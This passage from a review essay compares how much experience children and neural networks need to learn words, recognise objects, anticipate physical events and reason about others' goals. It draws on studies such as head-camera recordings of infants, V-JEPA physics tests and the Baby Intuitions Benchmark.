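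Frank tracked word learning in language models by surprisal, a model's loss on a single word, because models don't start saying words at some age. As a model trains on more text, the surprisal of each word falls along an S-shaped curve, and the steepness of the curve gives a κ for that word. Frank measured this for 609 checklist words in GPT-2 models trained on up to 24 million words of conversation with children. The median κ was 1.16, and half the words fell between 0.93 and 1.46. Separate models trained on increasingly large samples showed no acceleration either. Other researchers trained GPT-2 and three other kinds of model on books and Wikipedia, and also found no acceleration. These results fit the constant proportional returns that the scaling law implies.

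### Whether the comparison is fair

Frank used different statistical methods for children and models, then checked whether this explained the difference. Fitting the S-shaped curve used for the models to the proportion of children who did not yet say each word gave median κ values of 6.3 to 10.2. Averaging over many children flattens such curves, and correcting for that raised the values to between 10.4 and 13.8, so the choice of curve does not explain the difference.

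A harder problem is that a parent either ticks a word or doesn't, while surprisal changes by degrees. Suppose every useful hearing counts the same, and a child starts to say a word at exactly the 45th. If hearings come at random times but at a steady average rate, the odds that the child says the word rise around that point about as steeply as they would with a κ of 10.6. A high κ therefore does not prove that later hearings count for more.

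Frank's better evidence is the estimated number of times children hear a word before half of them say it. Within each class of word, such as nouns or verbs, this number is lower for words that children learn later. Frank gives the example of a toddler who hears "book" thousands of times before saying it, and a preschooler who hears "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeats it the next day. But the words differ as well as the ages. People probably say "ibex" mostly when there is one to look at, so each hearing may be more informative.

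Surprisal is also an imperfect measure of whether a model knows a word. Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2025), in *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it*, gave models pairs such as "sending" and the invented "monding", and checked which one each model rated as more probable. Their largest model that splits words into pieces, as GPT-2 does, was trained on 10 million words. It gave the real word the higher probability for 84 per cent of common words presented alone and 93 per cent in a suitable sentence. A model that processed text letter by letter scored at least 99 per cent in both tests. Surprisal in a sentence therefore reflects some knowledge of the surrounding grammar as well as of the word. This makes the estimate of 1.16 imprecise, but gives no reason to expect a true value near 10.

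The checklists also record only what children say. A toddler may understand a word for months before being able to pronounce it, so better control of speech could raise κ with no change in learning. Frank acknowledges this, and also that the study fits a formula to existing records rather than running an experiment. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses the problem with speech. It compared networks that link words to images with children aged 5 to 12, using a test in which the children only had to choose a picture. The children's scores still rose much more steeply with experience than the networks' did. However, unlike toddlers and networks, children of that age also go to school.

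Children's vocabulary clearly grows in a way that GPT-2's does not. It is plausible, but less certain, that older children learn more from each hearing of a word. The 10 to 1 ratio between the two κ values is not a ratio of learning speeds.

### Why children might speed up

One possible explanation is that children's brains mature. Memory and attention improve greatly in the first three years, and children come to recognise familiar words faster, which leaves them more time to make sense of the rest of the sentence. Standard language models have no equivalent, because their design stays the same throughout training.

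Children also get better at learning words as they learn more of them. A child who sees a cup, a spoon and a whisk on a table, and knows the first two words, can guess that "whisk" means the third object. Knowing some grammar helps a child tell whether a new word names an object or an action, and understanding what people usually mean narrows the choice further. Children pick up general patterns too, such as that objects with the same name tend to have similar shapes.

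There is some evidence against the simplest version of this idea. In 2009, Mitchell and McMurray added a rule to the bucket model that made each known word help with learning later ones. Frank reports that the rule changed the timing of vocabulary growth but could not make growth accelerate unless the spread of word difficulties already did so. If learning to learn is the cause, it probably involves more than a bonus for each known word.

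Frank thinks changes in the amount or order of speech are unlikely to be the cause. Parents do not usually adjust their language closely to a child's level, and training models on simple text first has helped them little. Richer conversation between parents and older children remains a possible cause.

### Matching words to what a child sees

GPT-2 learns words only from other words, while a child can also see what many words refer to. But a child who hears "ball" in a cluttered room could connect the word with the ball, its colour, the rolling or the dog chasing it. Because of this ambiguity, some psychologists have concluded that children need built-in assumptions about what words can mean.

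Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, tested how much a network could learn without them. A boy called Sam occasionally wore a head camera when he was between 6 and 25 months old. The researchers used 61 hours of the recordings, about 1 per cent of his waking life in that period, which gave 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

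One part of their network turned each frame into a list of numbers, and another part did the same for each utterance. Training made the two lists more alike when the frame and utterance came from the same moment, and less alike when they did not. Over many pairs, the numbers for "ball" moved closer to those for frames that showed a ball. The network went through the recordings many times, and the part that handled images had already trained on Sam's video without the words.

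The researchers tested the network by giving it a word and four frames, one of which showed what the word referred to. It chose correctly 61.6 per cent of the time across 22 categories, where guessing would give 25 per cent. When they trained it on frames and utterances paired at random, the score fell to 26.7 per cent, so the network had learned from which frames and utterances occurred together. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 66.7 per cent on the same frames.

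The network did much worse on photographs of objects against a white background, scoring 34.7 per cent across 64 categories, while CLIP scored 99.4 per cent. Much of what it had learned was specific to Sam's surroundings. It also confused "hand" with sand, because people mostly mentioned Sam's hands when he was playing in sand.

Researchers disagreed about how much the study shows about children. Jessica Sullivan, who helped collect the recordings, said in Scientific American's *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words* that she had expected word learning to need special machinery in the mind but had changed her view. Linda Smith called the study elegant but insufficient as evidence of how children learn. Eva Portelance, a computational linguist, pointed out that it covered only names for physical things, not verbs or abstract words.

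Sam's own behavior may also have made the recordings easier to learn from. Sam chose where to look and what to pick up, and adults often talk about whatever a child is attending to. In The Star's *From baby talk to baby artificial intelligence* (2024), Frank calls such footage "only the residue of an active learner". Vong and colleagues agree that Sam's actions and attention probably helped their network. Their result therefore shows that simple association can produce a first set of nouns from recordings like these, but not that a passive learner would have collected equally useful recordings.

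Later studies have made the result look more robust but also more limited. Vong and Lake (2026), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, used automatic transcripts to train separate networks on recordings from Sam and two other children. The best networks for each child scored 51, 49 and 43 per cent on new frames from that child's recordings. The lowest score was for a child whose parents often talked to each other about things out of view. Training on about 3.5 times as much of Sam's data raised accuracy on the original 22 categories only from 57 to 63 per cent.

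Frank and colleagues used far more video, 2,441 hours from 48 children, or about seven months of one child's waking life. They also varied how the networks had learned to process images. The best network used a vision system trained on about 1.7 billion images from the internet, and used the children's recordings only to learn to link words to images. Networks that learned to process images from the children's video alone scored far lower. The table gives results on the photographs of objects, where guessing scores 25 per cent.

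| Network | Source of the words | Source of the vision | Correct, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vong and colleagues | 61 hours, one child | The same child's video | 34.7 |
| Vong and Lake | Up to 221 hours, one child each | The same child's video | 28 to 37 |
| Frank and colleagues | 2,441 hours, 48 children | 1.7 billion internet images | 81.6 |
| CLIP | 400 million web captions | The captioned images | 99.4 |

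So a network can learn many common nouns from as much speech as a child hears, but only if it can already see well. No network has yet learned to see that well from a child's video. Networks therefore need more data than children to learn nouns largely because they need more data to learn to see.

Most of what people say around a child also refers to nothing in view. Frank and colleagues used a Google model to judge whether each video frame showed something mentioned in the utterance paired with it. They found a match in only 10 per cent of pairs, though human checks suggested the true figure was about 16 per cent. Training the best network on only the matching pairs raised its score from 81.6 to 88.8 per cent. Children who follow a speaker's gaze may be able to do some of this filtering themselves.

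In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) got a much worse result from 863 hours of an earlier release of the same recordings. Their two kinds of network scored 53.6 and 50.5 per cent on a test where guessing gives 50. The test was harder because it included rare words and grammar, and the networks' visual training used only the children's video. Similar networks trained on a comparable number of captioned photographs reached 66.5 and 61.9 per cent, so loosely matched speech and images were a large part of the problem. In *Objects Before Words*, Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026) propose picking out the objects in a scene, following them for a short time around each utterance, and matching the words to those objects instead of to the whole frame.

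### Learning a word from one or two hearings

The best-known evidence that children can learn a word almost at once comes from an experiment by Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett, published in 1978. An adult asked three-year-olds to "bring me the chromium one", adding that this did not mean the red one. According to *Remembering New Words*, a review of research on children's memory for words, 8 of the 19 children showed they understood "chromium" 7 to 10 days later, when choosing among nine objects. About two would have chosen correctly by guessing. Ten weeks later the children heard the word twice more, and 10 of the 19 understood it at the next test.

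Fewer than half the children passed the first test, so one brief encounter was often not enough. Later work distinguishes guessing a word's meaning from remembering it. *Prior Exposure and Toddlers' Sleep-Related Memory for Novel Words* gives the example of a child who hears "quokka" while looking at a kangaroo, a koala and an unfamiliar animal. Children quickly and accurately choose the unfamiliar one, but do worse at remembering the word when tested. *Mine, Mine, Mine* summarises earlier studies in which two-year-olds remembered little without help, such as hearing the name again, while three-year-olds who got such help could remember new words for up to a week. *Neurophysiological evidence of single-shot semantic mapping in the developing brain* cites several studies in which children aged three and over remembered a word for weeks or months after a single exposure, and three with contrary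 findings.

Trained language models can also use a new word after a few examples, through in-context learning. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* that this ability does not require training on trillions of tokens. They took sentences that shared an uncommon word, such as "ski", replaced the word with a placeholder, and trained a model to predict each sentence from those before it. Because the same placeholder stood for thousands of different words, the model could not memorise one meaning for it and had to work out the meaning from the sentences each time.

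The researchers then tested each model on words it had never practised on. The model received four example sentences for each of four words, then had to choose which word fitted a new sentence. A model trained on 5.8 million tokens of speech to children scored 72 per cent, and one trained on 7.8 million tokens of BabyLM text scored 77 per cent. Llama 3, a 2024 model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, scored 71 and 78 per cent on the same two sets after training on far more text. Wang and colleagues note that "dax", the made-up word they used with Llama 3, may have misled it and lowered its scores.

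This training is an artificial form of learning to learn, so it is relevant to Frank's explanation for children. It shows that a network can acquire the skill from about as many words as a child hears in a year if it practises the skill directly, but not that the network's ordinary learning speeds up. To show that, researchers would have to measure κ in such a model and find that words introduced late in training needed fewer examples than words introduced early.

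The model's task is also more like choosing the quokka than remembering its name. In-context learning doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model can use the new word only while the examples remain in its prompt. By contrast, eight of the children in Carey and Bartlett's study still understood "chromium" a week later, without hearing the original request again.

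## Learning to see objects and expect physical events

Networks struggle to learn nouns from children's recordings largely because they need so much data to learn to see. How much more data they need than a child depends on the visual skill. A few hundred hours of children's video can teach a network to track moving objects and judge which of two points is nearer. But networks needed billions of photographs to recognise distorted pictures as well as a teenager, and no network yet distinguishes possible from impossible events in realistic scenes nearly as well as an adult.

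Researchers test these abilities in two ways. In a recognition test, the learner sorts pictures into categories such as "dog" or "clock". The standard collection for networks is ImageNet, with about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. The other method, violation of expectation, comes from research on infants, who can't name anything. A baby watches a possible event and a similar impossible one, such as a ball stopping at a wall and a ball passing through it. If the baby looks longer at the impossible event, psychologists infer that the baby expected something else. For networks that predict video, researchers measure prediction error instead of looking time.

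### Recognising objects after watching a child's video

The recordings of Sam and the two other children in Vong and Lake's study come from SAYCam, a collection of 472 hours of head-camera video. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2023) trained networks on this video without labels. Their best method made altered copies of each frame and trained the network to produce similar numbers for them. They then added simple classifiers and tested the networks on nine tasks, including naming objects and recognising places. The table gives average scores as a percentage of what the same kind of network achieved after training on all of ImageNet.

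| Training data | Relative score, per cent |
|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 100 |
| 200 hours of short YouTube clips | 75 |
| All three SAYCam children, 472 hours | 70 |
| Sam, 194 hours | 70 |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 70 |
| Second child, 141 hours | 67 |
| Third child, 137 hours | 65 |
| No training | 19 |

Training on Sam's video worked about as well as training on 130,000 photographs. Adding the other two children's video more than doubled the hours but barely changed the score, so the amount of video was probably not the main limit. Variety may matter more, since networks trained on the same number of hours of YouTube clips scored higher. The networks trained on Sam's video also responded more to backgrounds than those trained on ImageNet. Orhan and Lake suggest that a network may need examples of objects against many backgrounds before it can separate the two.

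*How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need* (Orhan, 2021) estimated that a network would need a million to a billion years of video to match people. *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity* (Orhan, 2023) lowered the estimate to 20,000 hours, or about 2.3 years. The first estimate assumed that only the amount of video would increase, while the second assumed that network size and image resolution would increase too.

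For the second estimate, Orhan trained 78 networks on between half an hour and 4,971 hours of video, mostly from head cameras worn by adults, and fitted this formula:

accuracy = (a₁ log n + b₁)(a₂ log d + b₂)(a₃ log r + b₃)

Here n is the amount of video, d the number of parameters and r the number of pixels in each image. The a's and b's are fitted constants. Each doubling of the video adds a fixed amount to accuracy, which is larger for a bigger network with sharper images. With a small network and coarse images, the gain is so small that the estimate from the fit is still one million to 100 million years of video.

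The largest network Orhan trained put the right category among its top five guesses for 71 per cent of ImageNet pictures, after a final stage of training on 2 per cent of ImageNet's labelled photographs. With four times as much of everything, the formula predicts 94 per cent, above the 90 per cent that Orhan takes as the minimum for human accuracy. With half as many labelled photographs, it predicts only 84 per cent.

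Orhan describes 20,000 hours as 2.3 years, which counts 24 hours a day. At twelve waking hours a day it is 4.6 years, still well within a childhood. For distorted pictures, the formula predicts accuracy within two points of people's only at 25 times the scale of the largest experiment, or about 124,000 hours. That is 28 years of waking life at twelve hours a day, or 21 years at sixteen. Both the 20,000-hour and 124,000-hour figures are long extrapolations from a formula that would eventually predict accuracy above 100 per cent.

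### Motion, depth and the outlines of objects

BabyView is a larger and sharper set of recordings than SAYCam. *The BabyView dataset* (2024) describes 868 hours from 31 families, with sensor data on the child's head movements. The goal is 4,000 hours, about a year of one child's waking life.

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a world model on the 868 hours. The model receives one frame and a tenth of the patches from a second frame, taken less than half a second later, and has to fill in the rest. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the few patches from the second mainly show how things have moved.

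After training the network, the researchers extracted information from it by changing its input slightly and comparing its predictions. To find the outline of a cup, for example, they shifted one small patch of the cup and checked which other parts the network predicted would move with it. They didn't train it on any labelled outlines.

The network tracked points between frames about as well as leading systems trained with labels for that task. Given a pair of images like those from two eyes, it picked the farther of two points more than 90 per cent of the time. It outlined objects about as well as several systems trained with labels, though not as well as the best one. A version trained on 132 hours of recordings from a single child did about as well on most tasks, even when it went through the recordings only once, in roughly the order they were made. For these skills, the gap between children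 and networks has therefore nearly closed, without the hundreds of passes through the data that the best small language models needed.

Several things limit the comparison. Aw and colleagues did not test children, and used the specialised systems as a stand-in for human performance. They also themselves designed the methods for extracting motion, depth and outlines, which gives the system a prior that a child would have to inherit or learn. In their physics test, in which a hand pushes or lifts objects, a prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the real outcome than the starting frame was. The network scored near 100 per cent by this lenient standard. It doesn't learn the names of objects. It also works with only two frames, so the researchers couldn't test whether it expects a hidden object to still exist.

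### Distorted pictures

*The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann, 2022) compared networks with 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds, and the child then pointed to one of 16 icons, such as a bear or a bottle. In one experiment, the researchers changed up to 35 per cent of the pixels to black or white and told the children that someone had spilled salt and pepper on the pictures. In another, they smeared the pictures and told the children that someone had left them in the rain.

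Children aged 4 to 6 made more mistakes than adults, but distortion reduced their scores by about the same proportion. Much of the gap between the children and adults came from particular categories. For example, the children recognised only 36 per cent of undistorted clocks, while adults recognised 97 per cent. On distorted pictures, the children still did better than networks trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs. Networks trained on between 14 million and 3.6 billion photographs came close to people's scores and sometimes exceeded them.

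To compare the amounts of data, Huber and colleagues estimated how often people move their eyes to a new point. If each of these fixations counts as a new image, children aged 13 to 15 have seen about 779 million images. The only network that was about as robust had trained on 3.6 billion photographs twice, so it had seen 7.2 billion images, about nine times as many. But successive fixations often fall on nearly the same scene. If children receive only one new image per second, the network saw about 30 times as many images as they did, and if they receive one every eight seconds, it saw more than 200 times as many.

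The ratio also depends on how one counts the network's repeated views of the same photograph. One network trained on 14 million different photographs was about as robust as a six- or seven-year-old, and when Huber and colleagues counted each photograph once, they found that the network had seen no more images than children. The test also favoured people somewhat, because the researchers used only pictures that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments.

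Children and networks also seem to rely on different features. When a picture combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, 88 per cent of the youngest children's correct answers matched the shape. Networks trained on ImageNet more often rely on texture. This probably makes them easier to confuse with scattered black and white pixels, which hide texture more than outline.

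Poor eyesight in infancy may help too. Newborns see a blurred world with little colour. In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained networks on video that went from blurred to sharp and from grey to colour, and found that these networks recognised objects more robustly. Ordering the input may therefore help more with vision than it did with text.

### Chicks and networks with the same visual experience

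These comparisons depend on guesses about what children have seen, but experiments with newborn chicks avoid most of the guessing. Chicks can walk on their first day and need no parent, so researchers can control everything a chick sees from hatching. Justin Wood's laboratory raises chicks in chambers where screens show a single object. Chicks tend to stay near the first object they see, so the researchers can test whether a chick recognizes that object from a new angle by showing it beside an unfamiliar one and recording which the chick approaches.

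Chicks raised this way can recognise their object from angles they have never seen. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) lists other abilities that appear after the same upbringing, including picking out an object from its background and expecting it to still exist when hidden.

The laboratory then built a virtual copy of the chamber in a video game engine, moved a simulated chick around it, and trained networks on images from the chick's viewpoint. *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2021) used convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns all over an image. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) used transformers, a more general design with fewer built-in assumptions about images. Both kinds of network learned to recognise the object from new angles,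 as the chicks had, so they didn't need more data than the chicks for this task.

This is the fairest comparison available, because the animal and the network received nearly the same images. It suggests that some of the apparent inefficiency of networks comes from training them on different data from what animals receive. Even a single object can supply a lot of data, since twelve hours in the chamber at one image a second provide about 43,000 views of it.

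The result is weaker evidence about people. A newly hatched chick has a far more mature visual system than a newborn baby, and evolution may have prepared it to learn about one object quickly. The chicks also only had to tell a familiar object from an unfamiliar one, while children learn thousands of categories. No one can raise a child in such a chamber to run the equivalent experiment.

### What infants expect objects to do

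In a well-known experiment published in 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth through a half-circle, like a drawbridge. The researchers then put a box behind it. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped against it. In the impossible event, the screen kept going through the space where the box should have been. Infants looked longer at the impossible event, as if they expected the hidden box to still exist (permanence) and to block the screen (solidity).

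In 1992, Spelke and colleagues reported signs that younger infants expect objects to be solid. Four-month-olds looked longer when a ball was dropped behind a screen and then appeared below a shelf that should have stopped it. Infants of two and a half months did the same when a rolling ball ended up on the far side of a barrier. The four-month-olds showed no comparable expectations about gravity or inertia, so these expectations do not all appear at the same age.

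A five-month-old has been awake for about 1,750 hours, based on the average of 11.5 waking hours a day that Huber and colleagues use for the first year. This is an upper limit on the visual experience behind the result. Some psychologists think infants need very little of this experience because they are born with basic assumptions about objects.

### Learning physics by predicting video

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network could learn such expectations with no built-in knowledge of objects. The network, Meta's V-JEPA, has an encoder that turns video into lists of numbers and a predictor that fills in the numbers for parts of the video that the researchers have hidden. It never has to predict individual pixels, so it can ignore details that are impossible to forecast.

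After training, the researchers gave the network the start of a video and measured its surprise at what came next:

surprise = | p(f(past)) − f(future) |

Here f is the encoder, p is the predictor, and the bars stand for the average difference between the predicted and actual numbers. The network gets a pair of videos right if the impossible one produces more surprise, and guessing would score 50 per cent.

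V-JEPA scored 98 per cent on IntPhys, a set of simple animated scenes in which objects may vanish, change shape or jump from place to place. On IntPhys's private test videos, it did at least as well as adults. It scored 66 per cent on GRASP and 62 per cent on InfLevel, which are harder. A network that predicted pixels and two large language models that accept video scored close to chance.

V-JEPA did not learn everything infants seem to expect. A smaller version did much better than untrained networks on permanence but no better on solidity or collisions. Garrido and colleagues suggest that objects may interact too rarely in the training videos, or that a learner may have to handle objects to learn how they interact.

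The researchers also trained versions of the network on smaller and smaller samples of online tutorials. The version trained on the smallest sample, 128 hours, still scored more than 70 per cent on every property tested in IntPhys. A five-month-old has been awake for about 14 times as long. But every version processed the equivalent of 30 years of video during training, so this one went through its sample about 2,000 times. Counting the repeats, it processed about 150 times as much video as a five-month-old could have seen.

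These scores may also be somewhat inflated, because Garrido and colleagues chose, for each property, whichever length of video before each prediction gave the best result. *Time-JEPA* (2026) used one fixed setting for all of GRASP and found that V-JEPA scored only 50.7 per cent, while the paper's new network scored 57.8.

### A harder test of physics

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses more realistic scenes than earlier tests, with shadows, detailed backgrounds and moving cameras. In every video, something blocks the view of an object, often for longer than in those tests, so the network has to remember the object. The videos test permanence, solidity, smooth movement and whether objects keep their properties.

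V-JEPA 2, a later version trained on far more video, did best of the models, with 57.5 per cent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the language models tested, scored 55.6. Adults scored 96.4 when the majority vote of three people counted as the answer for each video. No infant has taken this test, so the results don't show that networks are worse than babies in scenes this complicated.

*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) then tested whether video recorded from children's point of view would help. The table combines its results with those of Garrido and Bordes and their colleagues.

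| Learner | Hours of different video | IntPhys, per cent | IntPhys 2, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA, small sample of tutorials | 128 | over 70 | 54 |
| V-JEPA, SAYCam | 472 | – | 50 |
| V-JEPA, original training set | about 134,000 | 98 | 54 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 1.73 million | 87 | 52 to 58 |
| Adults | – | – | 96 |

The range for V-JEPA 2 comes from different test settings. Scores on IntPhys 2 hardly rise even with more than 13,000 times as much video, so a data gap can't be calculated for this skill. More video of the same kind seems unlikely to make up the difference without a change in the network or in how it learns. V-JEPA handles only three or four seconds of video at a time, which is a particular handicap when an object stays hidden.

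The poor result with SAYCam is weak evidence about what a network can learn from children's video. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) calculates from the training record that the model trained on SAYCam had processed only about 260 hours of video in total. The network trained on 128 hours of tutorials had processed 30 years' worth, counting repeats. Su and colleagues also point out that SAYCam contains far less video than a child sees and none of the feedback that children get from their own movements.

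### Whether surprise measures understanding

Infants may look longer at an event for reasons unrelated to physics. In the drawbridge experiment, the screen also moved farther in the impossible event, swinging all the way instead of stopping. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman tried to control for this by first showing infants the full swing until they lost interest, and by running a second experiment with the box next to the screen instead of behind it. But in 1999, Susan Rivera and colleagues reported that infants of about the same age looked longer at the full swing even with no box in the way.

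Prediction error has a similar problem. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) tested V-JEPA 2 on videos of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In both settings, the ball sometimes stopped at the height of the platform and sometimes kept falling.

| Below the ball | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling | Higher average error |
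|---|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible | Impossible | Ball stops |
| Opening | Impossible | Possible | Ball stops |

The network's error was higher when the ball stopped, whether or not stopping was possible. Someone who saw only the videos with an opening would have concluded that the network understood support. Hristov and colleagues also used separate videos to set an error cut-off above which an event would count as impossible. In the main test, this cut-off wrongly flagged about 69 per cent of the possible events.

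Changes that have nothing to do with physics can also raise a model's prediction error. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that a small world model's error rose when objects jumped to a new place. Hristov and colleagues found that the same model's error also rose when only the colours changed.

IntPhys and IntPhys 2 partly protect against these mistakes. Each scene comes in four versions, arranged so that the same movement is possible in one setting and impossible in another. A network whose error was always higher when a ball stopped would get only half the pairs right. V-JEPA's 98 per cent on IntPhys therefore can't come from a bias towards one kind of movement, but its error may still not reliably indicate impossible events in other videos.

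Xu and Cai checked whether V-JEPA's surprise, measured as prediction error, occurred where the impossible event was visible. They trained the network on BabyView and marked those parts of each test video. Early in training, they compared error across the whole picture with error in the marked parts alone, using 150 pairs of videos. The two measures gave different results for 28.7 per cent of the pairs. Neither picked out the impossible video more than half the time, so measuring error across the whole picture does not explain the network's failure. Xu and Cai note that infant studies have the same problem, since total looking time can hide a reaction to one part of a scene.

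A network's surprise sometimes closely follows human reactions. *GEOPHYS* (2026) compared a network's signals with adults' recorded brain activity during scenes in which one object went behind a screen and two came out. Both changed soon after the violation and reflected the number of objects. This suggests the network kept some track of the objects, at least in simple scenes.

Researchers can also look for physical knowledge without measuring prediction error. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell possible from impossible videos using the network's internal numbers. Hristov and colleagues used a simple probe on V-JEPA 2 and got 58 per cent on IntPhys 2. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports between about 55 and 68 per cent for a range of networks, including some that generate video. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports a best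 score of 78 per cent, from a probe that combines information across time. But the same network scored 41 per cent with a simpler probe, and the scores are all multiples of one fifty-first, which suggests a very small test.

Probes also learn from labelled examples of impossible events, which infants don't get. Even so, the networks perform well below adults, so they probably don't have a full understanding of these scenes that prediction error fails to detect.

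## Learning to reason about other people

Researchers know much less about how much data a learner needs for social reasoning than for grammar. Large language models can answer classic questions about what other people believe, but only after training on far more words than any child hears. Models trained on about as many words as a child hears mostly score near chance on tests of social knowledge. Children answer the classic questions correctly at about age four. Some psychologists think infants understand beliefs much earlier, but large studies have failed to confirm some of the evidence.

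### The false-belief task

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people want, know and believe. The usual test is the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. The child being tested has to say where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see Anne move it.

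Sally's belief has to be false for the test to work. If the marble had stayed in the basket, a child could give the right answer by saying where the marble was, without thinking about Sally.

Children under four tend to choose the box. They generally pass at around four, according to *False belief understanding in deaf children*. At the rate Frank estimated, children with average input have heard about 27 million words, or 36 million tokens, by age four.

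### Whether infants understand beliefs earlier

In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds looked longer when a person's actions didn't match her belief about where an object was. Other researchers found similar signs in children between 6 and 24 months old. Some measured looking time, and others recorded anticipatory looking, or where a child looked just before a person reached for something.

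If infants do understand beliefs, it is odd that three-year-olds fail when someone asks them directly. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) describe one possible explanation. Watching a scene demands much less of a toddler than answering an adult's question about what someone will do. Answering may take up most of the child's mental capacity and leave too little for thinking about the belief.

But many of the infant results have been hard to repeat. Kulke and colleagues (2018) reran four influential anticipatory-looking tests with the original materials. Only one reliably gave the original result, and it too failed once they removed flaws in its design. Doerrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) tried several methods with 66 two-year-olds and could not reproduce the results for anticipatory looking or for a test based on playing with an adult. In a large replication by Kaltefleiter (2022),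 children aged two to four did better than chance in one false-belief condition and worse than chance in another.

The largest study is from ManyBabies, a collaboration in which many laboratories run the same experiment. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) tested 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. It examined whether people look ahead differently when the person they are watching knows something than when that person doesn't, which is a simpler distinction than the one between true and false beliefs. The adults' eye movements differed as predicted, but the toddlers' did not. Toddlers in pilot studies had looked ahead to where someone with a goal would go, so they could follow this kind of scene. The paper, which Baillargeon co-wrote, leaves open whether toddlers lack the ability or the test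 failed to reveal it.

The evidence that children pass false-belief tests at about four is much firmer, so comparisons with machines should use that age for reasoning about beliefs and not assume that one-year-olds can already do it.

### Infants and networks watching the same animations

Evidence that infants understand goals is stronger. The *Baby Intuitions Benchmark*, or BIB (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021), is a test of this understanding that both infants and networks can take. It uses short, silent animations of simple shapes moving around a grid, seen from above. One shape is the "agent", and others are objects it may want.

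Each test begins with eight clips that show how the agent behaves. In the test of preferences, for example, the agent goes to the same one of two objects in every clip, and that object is always in roughly the same place. Then the objects swap places. In one ending the agent goes to the same object as before, and in the other it goes to the same place as before, where the other object now is. An observer who thinks the agent wants the first object should be more surprised by the second ending, even though the agent's movement looks more familiar.

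*Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) compared 11-month-olds with three neural networks. The infants watched the animations at home over video calls. The first experiment covered two tasks and the second all six, with 47 to 49 infants per task. The researchers trained the networks on thousands of similar animations showing only expected behaviour, and measured a network's surprise by its largest prediction error at any moment in the clip.

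The table shows the infants' results next to the scores Gandhi and colleagues reported for the network that predicts the next video frame. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| What an observer should expect | 11-month-olds | Video network, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| An agent wants a particular object, not a place | Yes, in both experiments | 48 |
| A new agent may want something different | No clear evidence | 50 |
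| An agent may choose another object if its usual one is blocked | No clear evidence | 74 |
| An agent takes an efficient path around obstacles | Yes, in both experiments | over 99 |
| An agent that used to take inefficient paths may do so again | No clear evidence | 50 |
| An agent fetches a key only if a barrier blocks its object | No clear evidence | 63 to 100 |

The network's mistakes show that it had learned simpler rules. In about 70 per cent of the preference tests, it predicted that the agent would go to whichever object was closer. Another network scored only 26 per cent on these tests because it predicted that the agent would return to the same place. In the key task, the video network nearly always predicted that the agent would go straight to the object. It therefore scored almost 100 per cent when there was no barrier, but only 63 per cent when the barrier was sometimes in the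 way and the agent needed the key.

The infants did not do especially well either. They succeeded on two of the six tasks, and the preference result in the second experiment was barely statistically significant. Earlier studies that used real people or familiar tools had found several of the missing abilities in infants of about this age. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the infants may have been confused by changes to the grid's layout and may not have understood how the key worked.

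The benchmark therefore shows a clear difference between infants and networks in one ability, recognising that an agent wants a particular object. It doesn't cleanly measure the difference in how much data infants and networks need to learn that ability. The training set contained 28,000 sequences of nine clips, while infants saw eight clips before each test. But an 11-month-old has been awake for about 3,900 hours and has spent many of them watching people, whereas these networks had learned about agents only from the animations.

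Later systems have done better. In *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions*, Hein and Diepold found that a transformer trained on video matched infants more closely than the earlier networks did, although their analysis of its errors was less favourable. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) describes a program with a built-in model of how agents act on their goals, so it doesn't have to learn one from the animations. None of these results concerns false beliefs, because the benchmark doesn't test them.

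### Language models and false beliefs

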